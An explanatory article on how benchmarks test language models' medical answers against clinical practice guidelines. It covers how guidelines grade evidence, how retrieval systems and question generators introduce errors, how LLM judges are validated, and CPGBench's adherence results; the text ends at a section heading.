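# Testing medical question answering against clinical guidelines: how the benchmarks are built and how far to trust them

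## Clinical guidelines and the systems tested against them

Guideline-based benchmarks test how well artificial intelligence systems answer medical questions, using clinical practice guidelines as the answer key. The systems run on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply. In a clinical practice guideline, an expert body reviews the evidence and recommends what to do for a particular group of patients. Researchers turn these recommendations into questions, give them to a model and compare its answers with the recommendations. A benchmark is a fixed set of such questions and a method for scoring the answers.

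### What a guideline is and who writes it

The usual definition of a clinical guideline comes from the Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011). It requires recommendations that aim to improve patient care and are based on a systematic review of the evidence and a weighing of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. Clinicians also loosely call consensus statements and position papers guidelines, although these often don't meet the definition.

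In the United Kingdom, the main issuer of clinical guidelines is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), founded in 1999. Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, downloaded its 300 general and clinical guidelines in July 2025 and found a mean length of 9,611 words. That length may partly explain why a busy doctor might prefer to ask a machine. The World Health Organization (WHO) writes guidelines for all countries. In the United States, several bodies write them. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN) covers cancer and updated its guidelines a record 241 times in 2024. The American Heart Association (AHA) and the American College of Cardiology (ACC) have written heart guidelines together since the 1980s. Otto, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Methodology Manual and Policies of the ACC/AHA Joint Committee*,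 describe the goal as practices that meet the needs of most patients in most circumstances, and say that guidelines do not replace clinical judgment.

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) deals only with prevention, such as screening, in people who have no symptoms of the condition in question. Its grades determine which services most insurers must cover without a copay, as AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) explains. The grades also depend on who sits on the panel. In September 2026 the US health secretary named eight new members to the 16-seat body, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health* (2026), and in November the panel considered recommendations for the first time since March 2025. A recommendation needs votes from two thirds of the members. The USPSTF publishes no minority reports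 and leaves the vote count out of its minutes, so readers cannot tell from a grade how divided the panel was.

### The parts of a recommendation

A recommendation is one actionable statement in a guideline, and researchers build test questions from individual recommendations. For example, NICE advises clinicians to "consider" catheter-directed thrombolysis for some people with deep vein thrombosis (DVT), a blood clot in a deep vein, usually of the leg. In this treatment, a doctor threads a tube to the clot and delivers a drug that dissolves it. The advice covers people with a symptomatic clot in the large veins of the pelvis and upper thigh who have had symptoms for less than 14 days and have good functional status, a life expectancy of at least a year, and a low risk of bleeding. The recommendation ends with the date 2012.

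The recommendation specifies a group of patients, an action, a strength (the word "consider") and a date. The patient group takes up most of the words and matters most for testing, because a model that gives the treatment but omits the bleeding risk has the recommendation wrong. Sometimes the same action has a different strength for different patient groups. For colorectal cancer screening, the Congressional Research Service's *The United States Preventive Services Task Force* lists a B grade for ages 45 to 49, an A for ages 50 to 75 and a C above 75.

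The line of text also lacks the certainty of evidence, which is how confident the panel is in the studies behind the advice. Panels judge certainty separately from strength, and the main scheme for judging both is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). An informal group of researchers began it in 2000. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* reports that more than 120 organisations now use or endorse it.

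A GRADE panel first rates the certainty of the evidence for each important outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. The panel lowers the rating for risk of bias, imprecise estimates, inconsistent results, indirect evidence (from different patients, say) or signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. It can raise the rating if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if any remaining bias would have hidden it. According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, the overall rating is usually the lowest among the outcomes critical to the decision. *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS* explains that a high rating means the raters are very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate, and a very low rating means they think it is probably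 substantially different.

Each recommendation has a direction (for or against) and a strength (strong or conditional, also called weak). In *Core GRADE 7*, Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) reserve "strong" for cases where the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones. The panel primarily considers the balance of benefits, harms and burdens, the certainty of the evidence, and what patients value. Costs, feasibility and equity are secondary. Low certainty nearly always leads to a conditional recommendation, but a recommendation may also be conditional because excellent evidence shows that a drug's benefits and harms are close to even. According to the *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment*, all or almost all informed patients would follow a strong recommendation, whereas a substantial minority would decline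 a conditional one.

Issuers write these judgments down in different ways, and anyone who builds an answer key from several of them has to translate.

- WHO follows GRADE. The panel behind *Hypertension Pharmacological Treatment in Adults* rated certainty on the four levels and sorted its recommendations into strong and conditional.
- NICE decided against strength labels and puts strength into the verb. NICE uses "offer" where there is clear and strong evidence of benefit and "consider" where the benefit is less certain. The details of the evidence sit in separate review documents.
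- The AHA gives two codes. In the American Heart Association's *Applying Class of Recommendation and Level of Evidence to Clinical Strategies* (2019), the class stands for strength and the level for the quality of the evidence.
- The USPSTF folds certainty and size of benefit into one letter. An A means high certainty of a substantial net benefit. A B can mean high certainty of a moderate benefit or moderate certainty of a substantial one, and the letter does not reveal which. C means a small benefit, for selected patients, and D advises against the service.

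The schemes also handle weak evidence differently. When certainty is low, a GRADE panel can still issue a conditional recommendation, whereas the USPSTF issues an "I statement", which declares the evidence insufficient and makes no recommendation. The right answer to a test question on such a topic might therefore be "consider it" under GRADE and "the evidence is insufficient" under the USPSTF scheme.

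### Closed-book and retrieval-augmented systems

A closed-book system answers from what the model learned in training, with no documents supplied. The training data probably includes guideline text, mixed with older editions, textbooks and web pages, but the model has no source document to cite. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that models usually recognised the content of a recommendation but could seldom name the guideline it came from.

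In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a document collection and the model answers from the passages found. Lewis and colleagues built a RAG system for the 300 NICE guidelines, and their account describes the usual steps.

1. **Split.** A whole guideline is too long and too varied to retrieve in one piece, so the developers cut each one at its headings. They divided pieces of more than 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), with a 50-token overlap, and merged pieces of fewer than 200 with their neighbours. This left 10,195 chunks.
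2. **Index.** An embedding model turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, a vector, such that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A second index records the words themselves and gives more weight to rare ones, which helps with drug names and unusual diseases.
3. **Search.** The system converts the user's question in the same way and picks out the chunks that match it best. How often the right chunk comes up is a matter for retrieval metrics.
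4. **Generate.** The language model receives the question and the retrieved chunks together, with an instruction to answer from them.
5. **Cite.** Many systems then attach references to the passages, so that the reader can check.

An error at any step affects the steps after it. If the splitter cut the thrombolysis recommendation just before its four conditions, the search could return a passage that seems to favour the treatment for anyone with that kind of clot, and a model that followed the passage exactly would give dangerous advice.

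Some developers leave out the fourth step. Lewis and colleagues describe a chatbot for the guidelines of University College London Hospital that finds the relevant text and displays it word for word. Such a system cannot invent text, but it can still show the wrong passage. Its developers tested it on only six small documents.

### Correct and supported

An answer is correct if it gives the advice that the current, applicable recommendation has for the patient. An answer is supported if the text that the model received or cited is enough to establish the answer's claims. Researchers often measure support as faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that a reader can infer from the passages the model received. Correctness and support often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

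A 55-year-old has a first deep vein thrombosis (DVT) with no evident cause. Clots like this sometimes come from an undiagnosed cancer, but the patient's history, examination and routine blood tests show no sign of one. In 2012 NICE advised doctors to consider a CT scan to look for cancer in all such patients over 40. It reversed this advice in 2020 and now advises against further cancer investigations unless the patient has relevant symptoms or signs.

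| | Supported by the text | Not supported by the text |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | The system advises against a scan without relevant symptoms or signs, and cites the 2020 recommendation. | The system gives the same advice, but cites NICE's recommendation on compression stockings, which has no bearing on cancer. |
| **Wrong** | *Outdated source:* the system advises the doctor to consider a CT scan, and cites the 2012 recommendation, which contains that very advice. *Wrong patient:* a 78-year-old asks about colorectal cancer screening; the system replies that it has an A grade, and cites the text for ages 50 to 75. | The system advises a whole-body PET scan for the patient with the clot, and cites the 2020 recommendation, which advises against further investigations. |

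A faithfulness score cannot detect the cases in the lower left cell. Every claim in the answer about the CT scan matches its passage, so the answer gets full marks. The screening case is slightly less clear. A strict grader could object that a text about people aged 50 to 75 doesn't support any claim about a 78-year-old, but a grader who checks the claims one at a time ("screening has an A grade") will pass them all.

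Outdated text is also easy to pick up by accident. NICE still hosts *Venous thromboembolic diseases* (2012) because it contains evidence reviews that later updates did not change. A notice at the front identifies the recommendations as the original ones and points readers to the current guideline. A RAG system that splits the document into chunks separates this notice from the old advice, so it can retrieve the advice without the notice.

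In the upper right cell, by contrast, the advice matches the key but the cited passage does not support it. A test that compares only the final advice with the key will pass this answer, but a doctor who follows the citation will find a paragraph about stockings. Citation checks are meant to catch this kind of error.

### From exam keys to guidelines

Early medical benchmarks took their questions from licensing examinations such as the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Each item has a short patient case and four or five options, one of which is correct. The format is easy to score, and it suited a time when it was unclear whether models knew any medicine at all. Models came to do well on it, but their scores turned out to be a poor guide to performance in practice, where patients don't come with a list of options that includes the right answer. Lewis and colleagues remark that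 results on curated benchmarks are satisfactory while real-world performance is harder to quantify.

An exam key also gives researchers little beyond the correct letter, so they can't use it alone to test whether an answer is supported. A guideline is a public text, so anyone can check the key against it, and researchers can give the same text to a RAG system and test whether the system's answer follows from it. The guideline's date lets graders separate an answer that was right in 2012 from one that is right now. Its issuer matters because advice differs between countries. The USPSTF, for example, writes for people living in the United States and warns that its recommendations may not suit populations with very different patterns of disease or health systems. Graders can also use the stated strength of a recommendation to mark down a model that presents a treatment as required when NICE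 only asks doctors to consider it.

Tan and colleagues extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines. For each recommendation, they recorded the institution, date, country, strength, level of evidence, clinical context and recommended action.

The Institute of Medicine presents guidelines as an aid to decisions by clinicians and patients, and rejects a single approach for everyone. This limits a guideline's authority as an answer key. A model that departs from a conditional recommendation for a good reason may be giving sound advice, but a simple comparison with the guideline will count that advice as an error.

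### LLM judges and Cohen's kappa

There are too many free-text answers for clinicians to grade them all. Tan and colleagues, for example, collected 514,480 responses from eight models. Like many researchers, they used an LLM judge, a large language model that grades another model's answers. The judge typically receives the question, the answer, and either the recommendation or a list of points to look for, and returns a verdict. It is fast and cheap, but it can misread an answer or overlook the same errors as the model it grades. Researchers therefore have clinicians grade a sample and compare their grades with the judge's.

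Raw agreement flatters such a comparison. If a judge and a clinician each pass 80% of answers, they will agree on 68% of them even if both hand out their marks at random (0.8 × 0.8 for the shared passes plus 0.2 × 0.2 for the shared fails). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Tan and colleagues had 56 clinicians check their pipeline and report kappas between 0.62 and 0.84 depending on the task, which they call substantial agreement. But at a kappa of 0.62, two graders who each pass 80% of answers disagree on about one answer in eight, and if each passes half, they disagree on nearly one in five.

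## How guideline text is turned into test questions

To build a benchmark from guidelines, researchers choose the guidelines, discard documents that only resemble guidelines, extract the recommendations, and write questions or have a language model generate them. They then filter the questions and ask clinicians to check the rest. An error at any of these steps can put a wrong answer in the answer key, and a model that gives good advice will then lose marks.

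### Choosing the guidelines

Benchmark builders first choose whose guidelines, and from which year, will define the correct answers. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, used four European Society of Cardiology guidelines and took half of their 160 questions from the newest, a 2025 guideline on heart valve disease. They wanted models to fall back on older editions so that they could study the resulting errors. Tan and colleagues' CPGBench mixes guidelines from nine countries and regions. Canada supplies 22.3% of its recommendations and the United States 13.3%, so a model's overall score depends quite heavily on Canadian advice.

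A recommendation can be older than the guideline that contains it, which complicates filtering by date. NICE published guideline NG158 in 2020 and last reviewed it on 1 May 2026, but its recommendation on catheter-directed thrombolysis dates from 2012. Tan and colleagues kept only material from 2015 onwards. Under a rule like theirs, benchmark builders would include the recommendation if they used the guideline's date and exclude it if they used the recommendation's own date, even though it is still NICE's current advice.

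Anyone can read NICE's guidelines for free, but its *UK Open Content Licence* does not cover uses in artificial intelligence. For those, NICE requires written permission and a signed agreement, and charges a fee if the use is international. Its licences also exclude third-party content such as the British National Formulary, a reference work on medicines.

Many of the documents on a guideline website are not guidelines. Lewis and colleagues downloaded 2,164 NICE documents and kept the 300 whose codes mark them as general or clinical guidelines. Tan and colleagues collected 6,115 documents from many websites with no common system of codes, so they used a language model, GPT-4o, to classify each one. It classified 4,792 as guidelines, and the date rule reduced these to 3,418. No clinician checked the classifications. The corpus still contains a NICE document on a single operation (nerve transfer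 for people with tetraplegia) and one on a single drug (tebentafusp, for a cancer of the eye). NICE writes such documents to assess one treatment, so they make a poor answer key for a question about which treatment a patient should have.

### Extracting the recommendation

Researchers next divide each recommendation into fields, so that they can write questions about the parts and grade them separately. For thrombolysis, the record might look like this:

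| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | NICE, NG158, recommendation 1.6.1 |
| Date | 2012 |
| Patients | Adults, not pregnant, with a symptomatic iliofemoral DVT (a clot in the large veins of the pelvis and upper thigh) |
| Conditions, all required | Symptoms for under 14 days; good functional status; life expectancy of at least a year; low bleeding risk |
| Action | Catheter-directed thrombolysis |
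| Strength | "Consider" |
| Certainty of evidence | Absent from the recommendation |

The recommendation applies only to adults who are not pregnant, but NICE states these limits in the guideline's overview rather than in the recommendation itself. A program that reads one recommendation at a time will miss them.

NICE joins the four conditions in its thrombolysis recommendation with "and", so a patient must meet all of them, but extraction can easily separate them. In *Building a Silver-Standard Dataset from NICE Guidelines for Clinical LLMs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini model to extract statements from ten guidelines, and told it to split any sentence with several conditions into separate statements. That makes sense for a list of alternatives, but here it could separate the treatment from the bleeding risk, just as a badly placed cut can when a RAG system splits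 the text.

A paper can even name the wrong issuer for a guideline. Ding and colleagues present their sources as NICE guidelines, but their statement on anaphylaxis, which gives a dose of adrenaline, seems to come from Resuscitation Council UK. The council's emergency guideline is the only one on anaphylaxis in their reference list.

Annotators for Tan and colleagues compared 1,160 extracted recommendations with the 106 documents they came from. The strength of the recommendation was the least reliable field, fully correct in 94.48% of cases. The annotators started from what the program had extracted, so the check measures how often an extracted recommendation is right but not how many the program missed. The researchers also cut off any text beyond GPT-4o's limit of 128,000 tokens, so the model did not receive the end of the longest documents.

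Some of the errors came from text that reads like a recommendation but sits in another part of the document, such as a committee's comments. The thrombolysis recommendation has a similar copy in a separate document on an ultrasound-assisted version of the treatment, where NICE's committee restates it with all four conditions. A program that extracts this copy will record the wrong source and omit the 2012 date. If NICE changes NG158, the copy may still contain the old advice.

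Masimov and colleagues avoided much of this by typing the tables, figures and boxes of their four guidelines into structured records by hand and checking each record against the original PDF. Few teams could do the same for 3,418 documents, but a claim that contradicts one of these 627 records contradicts the guideline rather than a faulty extraction.

### One recommendation in four formats

Benchmarks differ in what they count as the answer. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) compares three of them. MedGUIDE gives credit for picking the right option, and MEGA-CDP also scores the sequence of decisions leading to it. LungCURE compares the model's plan for a lung cancer patient with the one the patient's own doctor wrote. The thrombolysis recommendation can likewise produce quite different tests, depending on how the builders write the question.

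The simplest is a recall question:

> For which people with an iliofemoral DVT does NICE advise doctors to consider catheter-directed thrombolysis?

A full answer names all four conditions and keeps the word "consider". The question tests whether the model learned the recommendation only if the test is closed-book, because a model that has the guideline in front of it need only find and copy a passage. The builders must decide beforehand how to score an answer that names three of the four conditions. Giving one mark per condition would be a mistake if it let a model pass without mentioning bleeding. A multiple-choice version ("under 7, 14, 21 or 28 days?") avoids that decision, but a model that guesses will be right a quarter of the time.

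A vignette, or short patient case, makes the model apply the recommendation:

> A 58-year-old man has had a swollen, painful left leg for a month. Ultrasound shows a clot in the iliac and common femoral veins. He works full time, has no other illness and has a low risk of bleeding. Should his doctors consider catheter-directed thrombolysis?

The patient meets every criterion except duration, because his symptoms have lasted a month and the limit is 14 days, so the recommendation does not cover him. NICE instead recommends an anticoagulant for at least three months, usually apixaban or rivaroxaban. The item works best when paired with a second version in which the symptoms have lasted five days and the answer is yes. A model that has only learned to associate iliofemoral clots with thrombolysis will get the second version right and the original wrong.

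The answer key for this item should say that the patient does not meet NICE's criteria for thrombolysis, not that NICE advises against it. NG158 has no recommendation against thrombolysis after 14 days, although it does have "do not offer" recommendations on other matters, including one on clot-dissolving drugs for stable patients with a clot in the lung. The committee that assessed ultrasound-assisted thrombolysis noted some evidence of its use in older clots, so an answer that mentions this is not necessarily wrong.

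Lewis and colleagues use almost the same question, with "symptoms for the past month", to illustrate a good search result. The thrombolysis recommendation gets a similarity score of 0.95, while a passage on hormone replacement therapy gets 0.15. The search finds the right text, but the correct answer to the question is no. Anyone who generates questions from passages and assumes that a matching passage means "yes" would put the wrong answer in the answer key.

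Leaving out a fact turns the vignette into a different test:

> A 58-year-old man has had a swollen, painful left leg for five days. Ultrasound shows a clot in the iliac and common femoral veins. He works full time and has no other illness. Should his doctors arrange catheter-directed thrombolysis?

The case description doesn't establish his bleeding risk. He may have had an operation last week, for example. The right response is to ask, or at least to make the advice depend on the answer, so the item tests whether a model identifies the missing fact. Multiple choice suits this badly, because an option such as "more information needed" reveals that something may be missing. The same gap can arise by accident. If the writer forgets to include the bleeding risk and the answer key calls for thrombolysis, a model will lose the mark for asking about the risk and gain it by assuming the treatment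 is safe.

The last format is a conversation that stops just before the clinician's advice. Suppose the man describes his leg and his scan over several messages. The clinician asks about earlier bleeding, recent surgery and other illnesses, and he reports none. He then asks whether blood thinners are all he needs, and the model has to write the clinician's reply. No one has mentioned thrombolysis, so the item tests whether the model raises it and presents it as a treatment to consider rather than one he must have.

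CPGBench uses this format. A model writes a whole conversation and marks the turn where the clinician applies the recommendation, and the researchers delete that turn and everything after it. The position of the cut can greatly affect the score. If the conversation about the leg had stopped before the clinician asked about bleeding, a careful model would have asked about it next, and a judge that checks only for the recommendation would have given that reply zero.

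### Generating and filtering the questions

Ding and colleagues had o4-mini write five patient scenarios for each statement, each with a one-sentence question that "leads to the statement as the correct answer". Under that instruction, the recommendation applies to every patient. A patient to whom it doesn't apply, such as the man with a month of symptoms or the man with unknown bleeding risk, could appear only by mistake. CPGBench has the same bias because its generator writes conversations in which the clinician properly applies the recommendation. A model could do well on either set while recommending treatments to people who should not have them. To catch that error, builders have to ask for cases where the recommendation does not apply.

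Masimov and colleagues based their vignettes on 89 real patients from 82 published case reports. They included only what doctors knew before treatment, so that the vignettes would not reveal what the doctors did next. They then used Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to draft the questions, because the models under test came from OpenAI and a question writer from the same family might share their blind spots.

Automatic filters come next. One of theirs removes near-duplicates with the Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between two sets, here the contents of two questions:

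J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. The team rejected a question if it scored above 0.55 against another question about the same patient, or above 0.45 against one about a different patient. This kind of filter can remove useful guideline questions. The thrombolysis vignette and its five-day twin, for example, differ in only a few words, so a strict threshold would reject one of them and lose the comparison that shows whether the model uses the 14-day limit. The team also checked for phrases that give away the answer and for numbers that did not match the guideline.

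The filter in the NICE dataset is looser. Ding and colleagues had o4-mini answer five yes-or-no questions about each statement, such as whether it concerns drug treatment or sets a target value, and one "yes" was enough to keep it. Only 22 of 522 entries failed. The filter checks only the statement, so it cannot catch a scenario whose patient lacks one of the four conditions.

### What clinicians find when they check

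Clinicians find many problems that the automatic filters miss. Masimov and colleagues sent a first batch of 32 questions to an internist with more than ten years' experience, who approved 20. The internist eventually approved all 160 questions, but 40 of them, one in four, needed a correction even though they had passed every automatic check. Some corrections may concern only wording, so the share of questions with a wrong answer key was probably lower.

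Reviewers' ratings also depend on the question they are asked. In CPGBench, clinicians gave full marks to over 92% of the cut-off conversations when rating them as a lead-in to the recommendation. When asked whether the whole conversation was clinically reasonable, they gave full marks to only 44.3%. Most of the rest lost half a mark for faults such as an inadequate explanation of a treatment's risks or an incomplete patient history.

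High agreement between reviewers can be misleading here. Two groups of clinicians gave identical scores 97.05% of the time when rating whether a conversation really contained the recommendation, yet Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was −0.01. Nearly every conversation got the top mark, so chance alone would produce agreement of about 97%. The items may well be fine, but these figures cannot show whether the reviewers would recognise the same bad ones.

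One clinician reviewed 150 randomly chosen items from the NICE dataset and found the scenarios realistic and the questions consistent with their answers. The clinician judged the statements by the same five criteria that o4-mini used, which weakens the review as a check. With only one reviewer, agreement between reviewers could not be measured.

### Expert-written and model-generated sets

AMEGA, which Fast and colleagues published in 2024, is an example of a guideline test from before automatic question generation became the norm. Tan and colleagues class it among the benchmarks that rely on experts to curate the questions. It has 135 open-ended questions on 20 patient cases in 13 specialties, and its answer key is based on US guidelines. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, describes AMEGA as rubric-based, meaning that graders check each answer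 against a list of points.

Newer projects have used models to produce more questions, or to cover health systems that earlier tests left out. *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025) describes Alama Health QA, a dataset built from Kenya's national guidelines. Schwietering and Lichtner (2025) presented *A Benchmark Dataset for Evaluating Large Language Models on German Clinical Guidelines* at the September 2025 conference of GMDS, the German society for medical informatics.

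| Dataset | Guidelines | Items | Writing and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMEGA | US, including NCCN, ACC and AHA | 135 open questions on 20 cases | Experts curated the questions |
| Ding and colleagues | Ten UK guidelines, nearly all from NICE | About 500 scenarios with questions | o4-mini wrote them; one clinician reviewed 150 |
| Mutisya and colleagues | Kenyan national guidelines | Thousands of question-answer pairs | Gemini Flash 2.0 Lite drafted them; Kenyan physicians refined them, and experts reviewed them blind |
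| Schwietering and Lichtner | Ten German guidelines of the highest quality level, S3 | 200 multiple-choice questions | Writer not stated; clinicians rated the questions |

Small sets give imprecise scores. If graders marked AMEGA's questions simply right or wrong, a model with 70% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, and more in practice because the 135 questions share 20 patients. Generated sets have a version of the same problem. The method that Ding and colleagues describe yields ten statements from each of ten guidelines and five scenarios from each statement, so the 500 or so items rest on about 100 recommendations. (Their results section instead counts 522 separate statements, which doesn't fit the method.)

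Their test is also narrower than its patient scenarios suggest. The models were given the guideline with each question and instructed to answer in its exact words, and the scores measure overlap with the original statement. On ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, Qwen3 scored 0.62, GPT-5 0.54 and DeepSeek-R1 0.43. A clinician read the two worst answers from each of the top two models. Two of the four came from the wrong passage. The other two contained the right information but also a lot of extra text, which lowers the overlap without making the advice wrong. A model could score perfectly by copying out the thrombolysis recommendation, without determining whether the patient qualifies.

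The Kenyan project involved clinicians much earlier. It indexed the national guidelines for Level 2 and 3 care (dispensaries and health centres) and used Gemini to write scenarios, multiple-choice questions and reasoned answers from excerpts, in English and Swahili. Physicians then reworked the drafts, and a blinded panel checked them for accuracy, clarity and cultural fit. The dataset separately measures how well models spot rare cases, reason step by step and adapt to local circumstances. Initial results showed significant gaps in how models handled local scenarios. Another Kenyan test, *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes*, starts from local cases rather than guideline text. It compares five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 cases sampled from a pool of 5,107.

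Clinicians with at least three years in the specialty reviewed the German set and rated 72% of its questions relevant or very relevant to practice. They considered 52% difficult or very difficult for junior doctors, but specialists mostly found the same questions easy, so a "hard" label in such a dataset needs to specify which doctors it applies to.

None of these projects had experts and a model write questions from the same recommendations, so none directly shows which writes better questions. *SafeLLM* (2026) comes closest, with 96 hand-written questions on a London hospital's acute care guidelines and a set on NICE guidelines that GPT-4o-mini generated by the method of Ding and colleagues. This time human experts reviewed every generated question. But the two sets are based on documents that differ in length and purpose, so a difference in scores would not show which way of writing questions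 is better.

On present evidence, a model can draft ordinary cases in large numbers, provided clinicians read all of them. Experts' own writing time is probably best spent on cases that a model told to fit the recommendation won't produce, such as a patient just past a threshold or a case with a missing fact.

### Guidelines as a model for long documents

*MedProbeBench* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses guidelines differently, as expert references for judging documents that a system writes. The system receives a disease and a list of required sections, searches for evidence and writes the whole document. The 50 reference texts contain 5,133 separate claims, 2,203 of them with citations. A judge model scores overall quality on 1,236 criteria, and other measures cover how many of the reference's claims the system reproduced and whether its citations support what it wrote. The best of 17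 systems scored 0.631 out of 1.

The reference texts come from the WHO Classification of Tumours, which experts use to define and diagnose tumours. Their sections cover topics such as tissue appearance, molecular pathology and prognosis but not treatment, so they are not clinical practice guidelines in the usual sense. The measure of search quality is also generous, because it gives 60% of its weight to finding the reference's sources and 40% to the number of sources cited. A system that cited as many works as the experts did, but none of the same ones, would still score 0.4.

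## Whether models recognise a recommendation and act on it in conversation

CPGBench, by Tan and colleagues, tests whether a model can recognise a recommendation when someone else gives it, and whether the model gives the recommendation itself when a patient needs it. For each of the 32,155 recommendations in the corpus, the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote a conversation in which a doctor gives a patient the recommended advice.

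To test recognition, the researchers gave a model the whole conversation and asked it to list the guideline recommendations in it, with the title of each guideline. Content detection is the share of conversations in which the list included the target recommendation, and title grounding is the share in which the model named the right guideline. To test use, they gave the model only the part of the conversation before the doctor's advice, without any instructions. Adherence is the share of replies that contained the recommendation. GPT-4o judged all the answers.

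The eight models came out between April 2024 and August 2025. The last column covers only the 6,632 recommendations that the researchers classed as safety-critical.

| Model | Content detection (%) | Title grounding (%) | Adherence (%) | Adherence, safety-critical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5 | 29.7 | 63.2 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6 | 13.2 | 50.0 | 48.7 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 71.1 | 4.8 | 49.3 | 47.6 |
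| Qwen3-32B | 84.8 | 8.0 | 45.9 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 7.9 | 41.8 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0 | 4.2 | 37.3 | 32.9 |
| Huatuo-o1-7B | 77.3 | 3.6 | 29.5 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.4 | 5.3 | 21.8 | 16.7 |

The models detected 71% to 90% of the recommendations, named the guideline for 4% to 30% (title grounding) and gave the advice itself in 22% to 63% of cases (adherence). GPT-5 scored 79.5%, 29.7% and 63.2% on these measures. Tan and colleagues call the difference between detection and adherence a "know-do" gap, meaning that the models know the guidelines but often fail to apply them. Detection is a poor measure of what a model knows, though the adherence figures may well be worrying.

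### Recognition and recall

In the detection test, the model only has to identify guideline advice that the doctor has given in the conversation, which a careful reader could often do without having seen the guideline. Every conversation contains at least one recommendation, and the judge ignores wrong items on the model's list, so a model that listed every piece of advice in the conversation would score close to 100%.

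Detection does not seem to measure the knowledge that adherence requires. Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, detected almost the same share of recommendations as GPT-5 but adhered to only about a third as many. Baichuan-M2-32B had the lowest detection score but the third-highest adherence. DeepSeek-R1 may have led in detection partly because it wrote the conversations.

Title grounding is closer to a test of recall, because the title does not normally appear in the conversation. It is a harsh test. In an example from the judge's instructions, the answer "Colposcopy Quality Improvement Committee national guidelines" scores zero because it lacks the words "Delivery of Colposcopy Services". Different bodies often give the same advice, so a model could name a real guideline that contains the recommendation and still score zero. Most models did better with titles from the United Kingdom, the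 United States and the WHO than with other titles. Four of the eight models did not correctly name any title from the European Society of Neurogastroenterology and Motility, a small specialist body.

The table does not show why a model left out a recommendation. The model may have lacked knowledge of the recommendation, had that knowledge but given other advice, or needed more information first.

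### What happens to a model that asks a question

GPT-4o scored each reply 0 or 1 for adherence using a long set of written rules. A reply passes if it contains the key content of the recommendation, and in doubtful cases a match of more than half is enough. No rule covers a reply that asks the patient for more information, so its score depends on whether the recommendation is for or against something.

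Two sensible replies that ask a question and give no advice can score differently, depending on whether the guideline recommends for or against something. A reply that only asks the man with the pelvic clot about bleeding scores 0, because it does not mention thrombolysis. But suppose a patient with an unexplained clot asks whether he needs a scan for cancer, and the model only asks whether he has lost weight. NICE advises against the scan without relevant symptoms or signs, and under the judge's rules a reply can satisfy that kind of recommendation by not advising the scan, so this reply would normally score 1.

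A model can avoid the problem by asking its question and giving the advice in the same reply. In one of the judge's worked examples, about testing for sexually transmitted infections, the reply asks about symptoms and recent sexual activity, lists the common tests anyway, and passes. A judge looking for a single recommendation therefore favours long replies that list many options, even if only some of them are useful to the patient. However, *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of newer models in simulated online consultations, found that models that asked more questions and wrote longer replies also covered more of what the patient needed.

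The judge's rules are lenient in other ways. Under them, the judge should not fail a reply mainly because it omits which patients the recommendation is for, so a model could recommend thrombolysis without mentioning the bleeding risk and still pass. In another worked example, the guideline recommends support from fellow patients for people starting eye injections. The reply passes because it says many people feel nervous at first, although it never suggests talking to another patient.

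No rule mentions the strength of a recommendation either, so "you need this treatment" can score the same as "this treatment is worth considering". *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* tested GPT-5 on four European guidelines for colorectal endoscopy. Its answers followed the guidelines closely whether the recommendation was strong or weak, but tended to overstate the certainty. Telling the model to match its wording to the strength of the recommendation helped.

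Tan and colleagues do not report how many of the failed replies were questions, so their effect on the adherence figures is unknown. Other benchmarks give credit for asking questions. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 2,005 cancer care items, including 348 that leave out a fact the decision depends on, where the right answer is to request it. *KlinikeBench* (2026) has a separate score for whether a model asks the questions a case requires. Claude Opus 5 covered 89.9% of them and reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases, but it met every criterion in only 29.4% of cases, partly because it often left out required clinical actions.

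*MedRoundsQA* (2026) reports poorer information gathering than *KlinikeBench*. Models had up to 20 turns to question a patient, but they collected only 10% to 37% of the structured information in the case and usually stopped early. Their diagnostic accuracy was 13 to 39 percentage points lower than when they received the full record at the start. The results probably differ because *KlinikeBench* counts only essential questions, while *MedRoundsQA* counts a wider range of facts. Tests should measure how well models ask questions, but CPGBench can penalise them for asking.

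### What the clinicians checked

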